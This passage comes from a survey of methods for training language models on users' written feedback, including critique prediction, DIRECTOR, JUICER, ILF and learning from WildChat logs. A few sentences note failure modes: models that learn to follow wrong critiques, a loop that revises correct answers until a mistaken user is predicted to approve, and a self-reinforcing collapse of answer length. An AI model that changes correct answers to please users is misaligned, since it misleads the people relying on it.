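Song and colleagues prove that if an untrained model solves a fraction ε of the problems, the signal-to-noise ratio of the reward gradient is at most √ε in any direction. The number of answers needed to find out even which way to move along one direction therefore grows like 1/ε. The untrained model solved 3.4 per cent of the path puzzles. If all of them were equally hard, about 76 per cent of groups of eight answers would contain no success, and GRPO would learn nothing from those groups, whereas the critic comments on failures too.

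Their other argument concerns the model's internal representation of a question and an answer. Even the successes may carry information about only a few of the directions in which this representation could change. For the neglected directions, they calculate how far feedback prediction moves the weights w in T updates:

E‖Π(w_T − w₀)‖² = ρ²λ² · ( T · tr(ΠCΠ) + T² · ‖Πm‖² )

Π keeps only the neglected directions, ρ is the step size, and m and C are the mean and covariance of the gradient from feedback prediction. The trace, tr, sums the variance along those directions. If the model's predictions of the critiques are consistently wrong in a neglected direction, m is not zero there, and the T² term soon dominates.

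The calculation assumes a simplified model whose answers still come from the untrained policy, and critiques that carry information in the neglected directions. It proves only that the weights move, and Song and colleagues state that they do not prove any improvement in reward. The same formula would hold for any added prediction task with a gradient in those directions, so it cannot show that predicting critiques is useful. The experiments are much better evidence of that.

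### Prediction without a reward

Song and colleagues tested feedback prediction only in combination with a reward, so their results show what prediction adds to training that already rewards right answers.

Two other experiments left out the reward, with opposite results. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained models only to reproduce critiques that GPT-4o had written of flawed answers. On six mathematics tests, these models scored 4 to 10 per cent higher than models trained to imitate answers, and they matched a reinforcement-learning model that had used 140 times as much compute. When Luo and colleagues tried the same method with their own feedback, the model's score fell to about a third of what it had been before this training.

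The most likely reason is the content of the critiques, and Luo and colleagues themselves point to how coarse theirs were. Their critic could call a solution sound, incomplete or verbose, but was not allowed to mention where it went wrong. A model can learn to write such verdicts without learning any mathematics. But a detailed critique of a proof contains much correct mathematics, and learning to predict it is close to imitating a stronger model's reasoning. Neither experiment used users' replies, which are often closer to the coarse critiques.

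### Predicting the reply before sending the answer

In their main experiments, Song and colleagues used the model's predicted critiques to update its weights, but the model did not use them when it answered. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to predict the user's reply to a draft and revise the draft before the user saw it.

At each turn the assistant can ask a question, write a draft, or submit the last draft that the user saw. After writing a draft, it also writes the reply it expects from the user. A fixed list of rules classifies this reply as satisfied or unsatisfied. A question mark or a word such as "wrong" or "instead" makes it unsatisfied. The assistant then revises the draft up to three times, until it predicts a satisfied reply.

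Training compares each predicted reply with the simulated user's actual reply. The user replies only to the draft that the assistant shows, so the trainer later asks the simulated user how it would have replied to each discarded draft. This step would be impractical with real customers. Training adds the prediction loss to GRPO and caps its gradient at half the size of GRPO's. The reward is the task score minus a small penalty for the user's time.

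The assistant was Qwen3-8B, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, played the user. The mathematics score is the percentage of conversations that reached the right answer, the coding score is the percentage of tests passed, and the writing score is the overlap in wording with a reference document.

| Version | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| GRPO with a plain prompt | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
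| GRPO with drafting and revising | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| The same, plus the prediction loss | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

The last two rows make the fairest comparison, because the model with the plain prompt learned to end coding and writing conversations after its first draft. The prediction loss added between 1 and 4 points, and between 1 and 6 when Zeng and colleagues dropped the penalty for the user's time. Several of these differences are hardly larger than the standard errors, which are about 1.7 points in mathematics and 3 in coding, and each version appears to come from a single training run. Still, the loss raised scores in all six comparisons. It also cut the number of user replies by 8 per cent in coding and 17 per cent in writing.

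The assistant did get better at predicting replies. In coding, the word overlap between predicted and actual replies rose from 14 to 44 per cent with the prediction loss. With reinforcement learning alone, it was 13 per cent. Some of this gain may reflect the simulated user's habits, because it was told to reply "ok" to any code that seemed to meet the requirements. The predictions also improved when a separate model judged the replies by meaning.

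Zeng and colleagues intended the assistant to ask a question when it lacks a fact that only the user knows, because it could only guess at the user's reply. After training, it asked no questions in mathematics and few in coding, but about a third of its actions in writing were questions. Pushing it to ask more lowered its scores in all three areas.

All of this depended on a very well-informed simulated user. In mathematics, the user could see the correct answer and objected until the assistant found it or had used its four turns. In coding, the user had the full specification. A draft that satisfies such a user is usually good. If the user held a false belief, the same loop would lead the model to revise a correct answer until it predicted approval. Zeng and colleagues name a study with human users as the most important next step.

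### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

The model of Luo and colleagues, which gives good answers when the prompt contains praise, turns the prediction around. This feedback-conditional policy learns to write the answer from the feedback, where the methods above predict the feedback from the answer. For an answer y that received the comment o, the loss is

L(conditional) = − log π(y | o, x)

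The feedback-conditional policy's notation resembles the hindsight policy's, but the two respond differently to a complaint. Given "I said YES or NO only", the hindsight policy corrects its answer to "YES". The feedback-conditional policy has learned which answers attract that complaint, so it produces one, such as "YES, water is wet."

Training needs no separate step to reweight answers by their chance of approval. The training examples pair the original model's answers with the comments they received, so a model that fits these examples perfectly gives each answer the probability that follows from Bayes' rule. Bad answers can stay in the training data because their comments mark them as bad.

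Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote eight answers to each maths problem, and GPT-5-nano commented on one right and one wrong answer. Training on these comments raised the average score on five tests from 27.0 to 28.8 per cent, while training to imitate correct answers raised it to 30.4. In a further stage, the model wrote new answers with praise such as "correct and clear" in the prompt, and was trained on new comments about those answers. If an answer received the comment "incoherent", the model learned to connect it with that comment. The score rose to 38.7 per cent, about the same as GRPO's 38.4. On tests of general reasoning, the method averaged 47.8 per cent, compared with 43.9 for GRPO alone and 47.5 for GRPO applied to a model that had first imitated correct answers.

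In a variant of the experiment, the method scored 32.8 per cent with comments in the style of a casual user and 35.3 per cent with comments in the style of a professional reviewer. Vague comments were therefore still useful to this method. But GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of comment in the same response, after seeing the correct final answer, which real users often don't know.

Praise for brevity made the model's answers shorter and shorter until their length collapsed. Shorter answers drew more comments on how concise they were, and training on those comments shortened the answers again. Luo and colleagues had to remove all praise about length. Training on written feedback can therefore create a self-reinforcing loop, much as training on a numerical reward can.

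Luo and colleagues used correctness to choose the training answers and numerical scores from GPT-5-nano to identify the comments that counted as praise, although the method is described as learning "without scalar rewards." The method also requires honest feedback. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that models trained with critiques in the prompt may learn to follow critiques even when the critiques are wrong.

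## Chatbots retrained on ratings, comments and corrections (2019–2022)

After 2016, Weston and colleagues at Facebook (now Meta) moved from question answering to open conversation and tried to improve chatbots using the chats people had with them after release. Small talk has no single right answer for a teacher to confirm, and people rarely grade the messages they receive.

### The self-feeding chatbot

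*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot that collected its own training examples. It picked each message from about 128,000 lines that people had written in PersonaChat, a collection of small talk between strangers. Paid workers, rather than members of the public, chatted with it.

After each reply from the user, a separate network estimated whether the user was satisfied. It had learned from 1,000 chatbot messages that workers had rated from 1 to 5, and from the workers' reactions, such as "What are you talking about?" It flagged 84 per cent of the failures, and 84 per cent of its flags were correct. Hancock and colleagues also tried flagging a failure whenever the chatbot was unsure what to say next. This caught nearly every failure, but only 39 per cent of the flags were correct.

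If the estimated satisfaction was above 0.5, the system saved the user's message as an example of what to say at that point in a conversation. This makes sense in small talk, where both sides play the same role, but not for a coding assistant, which would learn to request code as its users do instead of writing it.

Otherwise the chatbot apologized and asked, "What should I have said instead?" For example, one worker asked whether it preferred the beach or the woods for a picnic, and it answered with a remark about its knees. When it asked for a correction, the worker replied that it could have chosen the beach or the woods.

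The chatbot then learned to predict such replies as a side task, with the same weights it used for chatting. Hancock and colleagues describe this as an extension of Weston's method. Unlike Weston's network, the self-feeding chatbot was not given the message that had annoyed the user, so the side task could not teach it which messages annoy people. In a sample of 200 replies, 53 per cent were lines the chatbot could have used word for word, and another 24.5 per cent contained such a line. Much of the side task was therefore close to imitating suggested answers.

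Given 20 lines, the chatbot had to pick the one a person had actually said. The table shows the percentage it got right, averaged over 20 training runs.

| Training data | With 20,000 human examples | With 131,000 human examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human conversations only | 30.3 | 44.7 |
| Plus 60,000 messages from satisfied users | 35.4 | 45.0 |
| Plus 60,000 replies to the request for feedback | 37.8 | 45.8 |
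| Plus both | 39.7 | 46.3 |

On average, 20,000 feedback replies helped about as much as 60,000 messages from satisfied users, probably because each feedback reply addressed a mistake. Ordinary human conversation helped even more per example. Adding 20,000 human examples to an initial 20,000 raised the score to 36.2, while adding feedback replies instead took about 40,000 to reach the same score. Training on the chatbot's own messages, even those that seemed to have pleased the user, lowered the score from 30.3 to 22.7.

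All of these scores measure agreement with human replies in PersonaChat, which is only indirect evidence that users would prefer the retrained chatbot.

### Several kinds of feedback on the same chatbots

*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) made the period's most direct comparison of ratings, comments and corrections. Over about six months, more than 700 paid workers asked chatbots for help with tasks such as finding healthy recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. The chatbots could search the internet, and the two main ones, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, each had about 3 billion weights.

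The workers rated every answer as good or bad. For a bad answer, they also wrote a comment, chose a reason for the failure and supplied a correction. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user asks what is happening in F1 these days. The chatbot searches for "F1 metric" and replies that F1 is a metric used for classification. The user comments, "Search was the wrong type of F1, not racing!" and suggests searching for "Formula 1 news". If the search was fine but the chatbot overlooked the useful part of the results, the worker marked that part. For any other fault, the worker wrote a better answer.

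The first training set had 38,523 rated messages. Workers rated 18,655 of them bad and wrote a better answer for 6,601 of these. The scores below are the percentage of answers that workers rated as good when they talked to the retrained chatbots.

| Feedback | How the chatbot used it | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| Ratings | Write several answers and send the one that a reward model scores highest | 36.1 | 53.7 |
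| Ratings | Imitate the answers that the reward model scores highest | 36.4 | not tested |
| Ratings | DIRECTOR | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Comments | Predict the comment | 37.0 | 51.3 |
| Better answers | Imitate them | 40.3 | 52.2 |
| Better searches, passages and answers | Train each part of the chatbot on its own repairs | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| Ratings and all repairs | DIRECTOR | 47.0 | 59.1 |

The retrained chatbots then collected a second set of feedback, nearly twice the size of the first. Training SeeKeR on it with DIRECTOR raised the word overlap with the workers' better answers from 19.0 to 19.5 per cent. Some of this small gain may come from the second set's larger size.

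### How DIRECTOR steers each word

A reward model can choose the best of several finished answers, but this is no help if all of them are bad. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, gave the language model a second output layer, a classifier that acts while the model is still writing. At each step, the usual layer gives every possible next token v a probability π(v). The classifier gives each token a second number, c(v), the probability that the text belongs to a good answer if v comes next. The model combines them:

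P(v) = π(v) · c(v)^γ / Z

Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and γ sets how strongly the classifier affects them. When γ is zero, the probabilities are the same as without the classifier. This is the reweighting by approval described earlier, applied to one token at a time.

Suppose the model has just answered "Is water wet?" with YES, and gives a comma a probability of 0.6 and stopping 0.3. If the classifier has learned from ratings to give the comma 0.1 and stopping 0.9, then with γ at 1 the products are 0.06 for the comma and 0.27 for stopping. Stopping goes from half as likely as the comma to four and a half times as likely.

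Good answers train both layers, while bad answers train only the classifier, so the model isn't trained to generate them. Both layers share the rest of the network and score the whole vocabulary at once, which makes DIRECTOR almost as fast as an ordinary model. However, a thumbs-down counts against every token in the answer, including the harmless ones. It also gives the classifier no information about the tokens the chatbot could have written instead. Arora and colleagues got better results when they pushed the classifier's output for all other tokens towards 0.5, a neutral score.

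Researchers tested DIRECTOR on toxic prompts, to which ordinary chatbots tend to give toxic replies. Human judges found 107 of DIRECTOR's 150 replies safe, compared with 54 for the ordinary model.

### Words against ratings

Comments improved BlenderBot 2 about as much as ratings did. They improved SeeKeR clearly less, by 2 points compared with 4 to 6 for ratings, and this is the only SeeKeR gain that Xu and colleagues do not mark as statistically significant.

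The experiment compared combinations of feedback type and training method, so its results don't show that a comment contains less information than a thumbs-down. The method for comments was weak. In the Formula 1 example, training made the chatbot better at producing the complaint about the wrong type of F1, but did not directly make "Formula 1 news" a more likely search. The experiment tried three methods for ratings, one of which could steer the chatbot away from bad answers word by word. Xu and colleagues say a better algorithm for comments might change the result.

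Workers' written feedback was very useful when the chatbots could imitate it. Training on 6,601 better answers written by workers improved BlenderBot 2 more than training on ratings of all 38,523 messages. But writing a better answer takes far more effort than clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and these workers were paid to do it. Xu and colleagues warn that asking the public for so much detail could drive people away.

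Predicting comments was also unreliable. With all of the data, the method raised the word overlap between BlenderBot 2's answers and the workers' better answers from 14.7 to 15.6 per cent. When Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) repeated the method on a fifth of the data in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, the overlap fell from 14.7 to 12.6 per cent.

### Turning comments into corrected answers

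Shi and colleagues designed JUICER to repair bad answers using the comments. They assumed that users often say what went wrong but seldom click a rating or write a better answer. To imitate this, they kept all the comments in Xu and colleagues' data but only a fifth of the ratings and better answers.

JUICER first trains two helper models. A classifier labels answers as good or bad, much like the one in the self-feeding chatbot. A corrector takes the conversation, the bad answer and the user's comment, and writes a better answer. It learns from 1,376 better answers written by workers, and from cases where the chatbot's next message after a complaint was good.

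The classifier then labels the unrated answers. For each bad one, the corrector generates 60 candidates and the classifier selects the best. Some comments are of little use for correction. For example, "You are talking nonsense!" identifies a bad answer but doesn't suggest a better one. JUICER therefore keeps only the roughly 62 per cent of cases where the comment resembles the chatbot's next message, and retrains the chatbot on the corrections and the good answers.

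In one case, a user asks which two sides fought in the Wars of the Roses, and the chatbot answers the English and the French. The user comments that this looks wrong and doesn't match the search results. The corrector then names the houses of York and Lancaster, which were not in the comment, but it also had search results to use. The overlap between the corrector's answers and the workers' was 20.2 per cent with comments and 18.4 per cent without, so much of its skill came from other sources.

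Workers rated 41.9 per cent of the retrained chatbot's answers as good, compared with 33.2 per cent before training and 39.4 per cent after training on the available better answers alone. Adding DIRECTOR raised the share to 45.5 per cent, close to the 47.0 per cent that Xu and colleagues had reached with all of the ratings and repairs. The workers' judgements do not isolate the effect of the corrected answers, but those answers raised word overlap by between 0.4 and 1 point.

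A corrected answer also shows which words of the original were harmless. About 28 per cent of the tokens in the bad answers reappeared in the workers' corrections. When Shi and colleagues stopped labelling those tokens as bad, the share of good answers rose again, to 47.8 per cent.

The classifier depended heavily on cooperative users. It was right about 95 per cent of the time on the paid workers' conversations when given the user's next message, compared with 75 per cent without it. It was right only 60 per cent of the time on conversations with the public, on a measure where guessing scores 50.

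### BlenderBot 3 in public

Those conversations came from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Meta said in its launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3*, that early experiments already showed the chatbot getting better and safer as more people used it. BlenderBot 3's training data included the repairs that workers had made to the much smaller chatbots. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, workers rated 64.8 per cent of its answers as good, compared with 43.0 per cent for a general language model of the same size given a few examples in its prompt. BlenderBot 3 had also trained on other dialogue data, so the difference can't be attributed to the repairs alone.

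Visitors could give a message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose a reason for a thumbs-down and then type a comment. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. Visitors rated about 4.5 per cent of the chatbot's messages. Their ratings were informative but noisy. Paid workers approved of 90 per cent of the messages that visitors liked, but also of 53 per cent of those that visitors called nonsensical. Some visitors were hostile, which made their feedback harder to trust.

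The retrained version, BlenderBot 3x, gave good answers 94.4 per cent of the time, up from 85.3. The researchers trained it on visitors' thumbs ratings and reasons and on the paid workers' judgements, but not on the typed comments. Because the training included the workers' judgements, the improvement does not show what visitors' feedback could have achieved alone.

### What later models changed

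JUICER needed a specially trained corrector because the chatbots of 2022 were poor at following corrections. Shi and colleagues also tried giving BlenderBot 2 the comment and instructing it to correct its answer. After training on the results, word overlap was 14.5 per cent, about the same as before. They noted that Jérémy Scheurer and others, in experiments on summaries, had found that only larger models such as the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 could revise a text accurately from feedback.

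Much smaller models can now follow corrections, at least on some tasks. Before Song and colleagues trained their Llama model, it could already benefit from critiques in mathematics, though not on the path puzzles. When a model can already follow a correction, a developer can ask it for the better answer without first collecting human-written corrections to train a separate model.

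## Rewriting an answer to satisfy a criticism and training on the rewrite

Once a model has rewritten an answer to satisfy a criticism, the trainer can fine-tune the model to give the rewrite when it sees only the question. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues tried this with 100 comments they had written themselves. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), they used 5,000 comments from paid annotators and named the method Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). Song and colleagues' self-distillation is a related reinforcement-learning method that also learns from rewrites that fail.

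### From a comment to a training example

ILF collects several rewrites for each comment, because some of them will miss the point. Given a question x, an answer y and a comment o, the model writes five rewrites, y′₁ to y′₅. A language model then judges whether each new text incorporates the feedback, answering Yes or No. The score is

R(y′) = p(Yes) / [ p(Yes) + p(No) ]

averaged over five wordings of the question. The trainer keeps the rewrite with the highest score, y′*, and minimises

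L(rewrite) = − log π(y′* | x)

This loss doesn't include the first answer or the comment. In the water example, the rewrites might include "YES", "YES, it is" and "Sorry, YES". If "YES" is selected, the model learns to reply with just "YES" without needing a complaint first.

Human evaluators preferred the rewrite chosen by the scoring to a randomly chosen one 56 per cent of the time, only a little better than chance. Choosing the longest rewrite did better, at 65 per cent, probably because 77 per cent of the comments were about how well the summary covered the important information. In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues had picked the rewrite closest in meaning to the comment. This worked for their own comments, which often described the ideal summary, but was no better than chance for the annotators' more varied comments.

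### The Bayesian reading

Scheurer and colleagues also derive ILF as an approximate form of Bayesian inference. Let G mean that an answer is good. Training should raise p(G | x), the probability that the model answers x well. For any distribution q over possible answers,

log p(G | x) ≥ Σ_y′ q(y′ | x) · log [ π(y′ | x) · p(G | x, y′) / q(y′ | x) ]

The two sides are equal when q is π(y′ | x) · p(G | x, y′), rescaled to sum to one. This is the Bayesian reweighting described earlier, with quality in place of user approval.

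ILF raises the right-hand side by alternating two steps. The first improves q, and the second keeps q fixed and changes π. In the second step, only the term Σ q(y′ | x) · log π(y′ | x) depends on the weights, so the best update is to train π to imitate answers drawn from q.

The comment helps with the first step, producing a correct answer. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 10 per cent of the time. If it tries five times without the comment, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one answer is correct. If reading the comment raises the success rate to 80 per cent, five rewrites will almost always include a correct one.

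The derivation makes two approximations. An exact version would weight each rewrite by how likely the whole procedure was to produce it. Nobody can compute that probability, so Scheurer and colleagues assume it is constant, on the grounds that human feedback is good. They also replace p(G | x, y′) with R, which measures whether the rewrite follows the comment. If the comment is wrong, a high R doesn't mean the answer is good.

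### The word-removal test

ILF needs a model that can follow a comment, and models at the time struggled to do this. Scheurer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models sentences containing up to ten insults and told them to remove one to three of them and leave the rest unchanged. The 175-billion-parameter model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5 per cent of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter model 8.2 per cent, and the smaller ones less than 2 per cent. Versions tuned to follow instructions did no better.

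By contrast, the 2025 and 2026 experiments described below use models with only 8 billion weights to rewrite answers.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

For each of 5,000 Reddit posts, an annotator compared two machine-written summaries, commented on the worst fault in a third, and wrote an ideal summary. An instruction-tuned GPT-3 wrote the initial summaries and the rewrites that addressed the comments. OpenAI did not let customers fine-tune that model, so the original GPT-3 was fine-tuned on the rewrites instead.

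Human evaluators then ranked summaries of 698 new posts. The table shows how often they preferred each method's summary to one written by a person, in two separate evaluations. The standard errors are just under 2 points.

| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3, no further training | 22.5 | – |
| Imitate its uncorrected summaries | 27.3 | – |
| Imitate human summaries | 28.9 | 35.4 |
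| Imitate rewrites (ILF) | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Best of 64 summaries, chosen by a reward model | – | 45.1 |
| ILF, then best of 64 | – | 50.8 |

The 4-point gap between training on the rewrites and training on the uncorrected summaries is the fairest measure of what the corrections added. The lead over training on human summaries is too small to mean much, especially in the second evaluation. Still, the rewrites were as useful for training as the human summaries, even though evaluators liked the human summaries themselves much better. This may be because the rewrites were closer to GPT-3's own style and therefore easier for it to learn. But training on them moved GPT-3 further from its original behaviour than training on human summaries did, which surprised Scheurer and colleagues.

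Using a reward model trained on comparisons between pairs of summaries to pick the best of 64 clearly beat ILF, which learns from comments, but it requires generating 64 summaries for every request. Annotators needed about 62 seconds for a comparison, 183 for a comment and 196 for an ideal summary, so paying people for comments saves little over paying them to write the summary. The case for comments is better when users write them anyway. Comparisons and comments also seem to carry different information, since combining them matched human summaries.

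Scheurer and colleagues also trained a model to write the criticism and then the rewrite. It reached 26.1 per cent in the second evaluation, 10 points below ILF, so learning to write the criticism did not help here.

In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues used just 100 comments to match the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. In a later comparison with much better human summaries, ILF with 100 of the annotators' comments won only 19.6 per cent of the time, no more than imitating uncorrected summaries. Training the model further in each of three rounds of 100 comments was no better than one round with 300. Training the original model afresh on the rewrites from all three rounds was better, winning 55.6 per cent of comparisons with the single round. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that the model forgot earlier corrections when it trained on later ones.

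### Programs that have to pass tests

Rewrites of short programs can be checked more strictly, by running tests on them. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, applied ILF to beginner-level Python tasks and kept only the rewrites that passed every test. In one example, a program should add up every other number in a list but adds up all of them. The comment explains the mistake and suggests stepping through the list two at a time.

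The model, with 6.1 billion weights, could barely use such comments. It repaired 2.0 per cent of programs when given the right comment and 0.4 per cent when given an unrelated one. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a second copy on 44 repairs written by people, and this copy repaired 19 per cent. It repaired at least one program for 78 of 128 further tasks, and they trained the original model on one repair for each of those 78 tasks.

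| Training programs | Correct on one try (%) | At least one correct in ten tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 59 |
| The dataset's own solutions | 22 | 63 |
| Repairs written by people | 33 | 68 |
| Rewrites based on human comments (ILF) | 36 | 68 |
| Comments and rewrites by an early GPT-3.5 model | 25 | 59 |

A gain of 10 points from 78 examples is impressive, although the test had only 100 tasks and the lead over human repairs is small. The comments were far better than most complaints from users. Annotators chose programs that looked easy to fix and spent an average of 27 minutes on each comment and repair. Chen and colleagues checked that every comment was correct. Even so, rewrites worked less often when a comment covered more bugs.

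### Rewrites guided by real users

A team at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, again including Weston, applied the method to real conversations in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). They started from WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, and kept English-speaking users who had 3 to 100 conversations and gave meaningful feedback. The training data for rewrites came from 1,268 users.

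To find unsatisfactory answers, they had GPT-4o compare two of a user's requests and classify the later one as a new request, praise, or another attempt at the same task, with or without feedback. It labelled 26.5 per cent of all user messages as another attempt with feedback. The prompt omitted the answer between the two requests, so GPT-4o had to infer dissatisfaction from the requests alone.

This label covers more than complaints. In one published example, a user asks what wearing a hood means in an invented world, and then asks how its social classes see the custom. The Meta team treats the second question as a sign of what the first answer could have included. It may just as well be the user's next question, in which case training on the rewrite teaches the model to answer questions users have not yet asked. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected conversations from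 1,058 people and classified 2.9 per cent of user messages as retries or revisions and 57 per cent as extensions of the earlier task. The models were newer and the categories different from those in the Meta study, so the figures are not directly comparable.

The team did not want to train on ChatGPT's answers, so they replaced them with answers from the model they were training, Llama 3.1 8B. They then had Llama rewrite its answers using the user's follow-up message. The instructions told it not to mention the feedback, not to make the answer much longer unless the user had asked for that, and to stay within safety guidelines whatever the user suggested. This keeps the answers close to what Llama would normally write, but the user was responding to ChatGPT's answer, and the complaint may not apply to Llama's.

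Each rewrite and the answer it replaced form a preference pair for training with the DPO loss described earlier, with the rewrite as y⁺ and the original as y⁻. ILF only makes the rewrite more likely, while DPO also makes the original less likely relative to the rewrite. DPO worked better than imitation in the team's tests. The prompt also includes a profile of the user, with up to five points that a language model has inferred from the user's past messages, such as a liking for numbers and concrete evidence.

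Before training, the team scores each original answer and its rewrite with an 8-billion-parameter reward model that takes the profile into account, and discards rewrites that score lower than the original. They also drop pairs in which the original was short or scored very badly, or the rewrite scored far higher, because such pairs often come from unclear requests. These rules may also remove some of the worst failures, which are the most worth correcting.

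### Scoring answers with a profile of the user

Many requests get no useful follow-up. For these, the team's second method has the model write 64 answers, and the reward model scores each one for quality and for how well it suits the user's profile. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the preference pair. The user's words affect training only through the profile, so the model learns the user's general tastes rather than what was wrong with a particular answer.

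The team tested both methods on 100 users, building a profile from each user's earlier conversations and holding back the last five. The first three columns show how often OpenAI's o3 chose the trained model's answer over ChatGPT's original one. The last two columns show scores on public instruction-following tests judged by GPT-4 Turbo. AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

| Training | Fits the user | Follows the request | Overall | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
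|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| New answers written without the user's reply | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by the reply | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Scores without a profile | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Scores with a profile | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

When the model also received the profile while answering, overall scores rose to 54.9 for guided rewrites and 52.5 for scores with a profile. Training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from 10 users.

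The only human evaluation compared the two trained models with the untrained Llama. Ten participants each compared answers at 50 points in the conversations, and preferred the trained models 72.6 and 74.0 per cent of the time. The participants were not the users who had written the messages, and they did not compare guided rewrites with answers written without the user's reply.

The team also tested rewriting on mathematics, using simulated users. They took 10,000 wrong solutions in which human annotators had marked the faulty steps, and generated comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Training on the rewrites raised the average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. The comments never gave the right answer, but they correctly located the first error, which many real users could not do. No comparison group rewrote the solutions without comments, so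 the experiment cannot show how much the comments contributed.

### How much the user's words add

Much of the improvement in these experiments would have happened without the criticism. In the table above, training on guided rewrites raises the overall score by 19.5 points, but training on answers written without the user's reply raises it by 13.8. On AlpacaEval, the reply adds 7.5 points before correcting for length and half a point after, which suggests that the replies mainly made the model's answers longer.

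The pattern was similar for summaries. Human evaluators preferred the rewrite to the original 59.4 per cent of the time when the model was only told to improve the summary, and 63.9 per cent when it was also given the comment. The comment made a bigger difference to how often the named fault was fixed. Rewrites fixed that fault in 30.8 per cent of cases without the comment and 49.6 per cent with it, or 57.4 per cent when the best of five rewrites was selected.

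A rewrite changes many things the user never mentioned, and training reinforces those changes along with the correction. If a user objects to one date and the model rephrases the whole answer, training favours the new phrasing as well as the new date. Chen and colleagues limited these extra changes by asking their annotators for the smallest possible repair. Methods that need no rewrite, described in a later section, do not train the model on one particular new text.

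Filtering the rewrites with a reward model trained on other people's preferences mattered even more than the user's reply. Without the filter, guided rewrites gained only 2.5 points in the evaluation on real users and 3.3 on the public tests, compared with 23.4 and 17.7 with it.

### When the judge cannot see the improvement

The comparisons by language models may undervalue what users contribute. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) made four faulty versions of each of 500 good answers, for example by swapping a cause and its effect. Models then repaired these versions with and without a comment. About half of the real complaints the researchers found expressed personal taste, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan, so they removed these and used 1,000 others. The table shows how often the rewrite fixed the problem,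 according to a judge that could read the complaint.

| Model writing the repair | Planted errors, without / with comment | Real complaints, without / with comment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 / 95.6 | 70 / 89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7 / 77.9 | 26 / 53 |

Comments helped both models, but the smaller one still failed to resolve nearly half of the real complaints. If those failed rewrites were included in a training set, they could be used as examples of good answers.

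Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the cases where only the rewrite based on the comment had fixed the problem, and asked a strong model which of the two rewrites was better, without showing it the complaint. For planted errors, it chose the corrected version in 80.9 per cent of Qwen's cases but only 54.6 per cent of Gemini's. For real complaints, the figures were 54 and 34 per cent. This second judge tended to miss the errors that a strong model could not find on its own, where a user's comment is most useful. The evidence from real complaints is weaker, because human annotators often disagreed with the first judge about whether a problem had been fixed. Their agreement with it was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for planted errors.

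### Complaints that mislead

A rewrite can do what the user asked and still miss what they wanted. Participants in *ThoughtTrace* privately noted their reactions while they chatted, and these reactions were hard for leading models to infer from the conversation. One participant, preparing for a trip to a conference, thought the assistant's checklist was generic and ignored the conference, but their next message only asked for a structured breakdown. A rewrite based on that message would improve the layout but could leave out the conference again. Jin and colleagues found that rewrites guided by the private notes were useful training data, but ordinary chat logs don't contain such notes.

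The complaint may also be false. If a model answers "YES" when asked whether water is wet, and the user insists that it is not, the rewrite that best follows the complaint is "NO". ILF would give this rewrite a high score because it scores rewrites on whether they incorporate the feedback. The Meta team's method would turn it into a preference for "NO" over "YES", unless the reward model gave "NO" a low score. Chen and colleagues could use tests to reject a bad repair, but most conversations have no tests.

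A reward model can filter out false complaints only where it already ranks the two answers correctly. If it wrongly scores the original answer above the rewrite, it will also filter out a user's genuine correction. A stricter filter removes more false complaints, but it also discards more of the corrections that the deployed model could have learned only from users.

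## Finding feedback in ordinary chat logs

Very few users press a rating button. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of Meta's AI chatbot put a heart on about 0.1 per cent of its messages. The hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and emotional bonding with the chatbot, and users often leave one as a friendly way to end the conversation. Written reactions, as noted earlier, are more common.

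Researchers study these reactions mainly in two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, and many of its users came to test or compare models. WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their conversations, and more of them brought everyday tasks.

### Five kinds of reaction

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted users' reactions into five categories. One author read the first 300 LMSYS conversations that had more than one user message and kept the 223 that were in English and inoffensive.

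| The user | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
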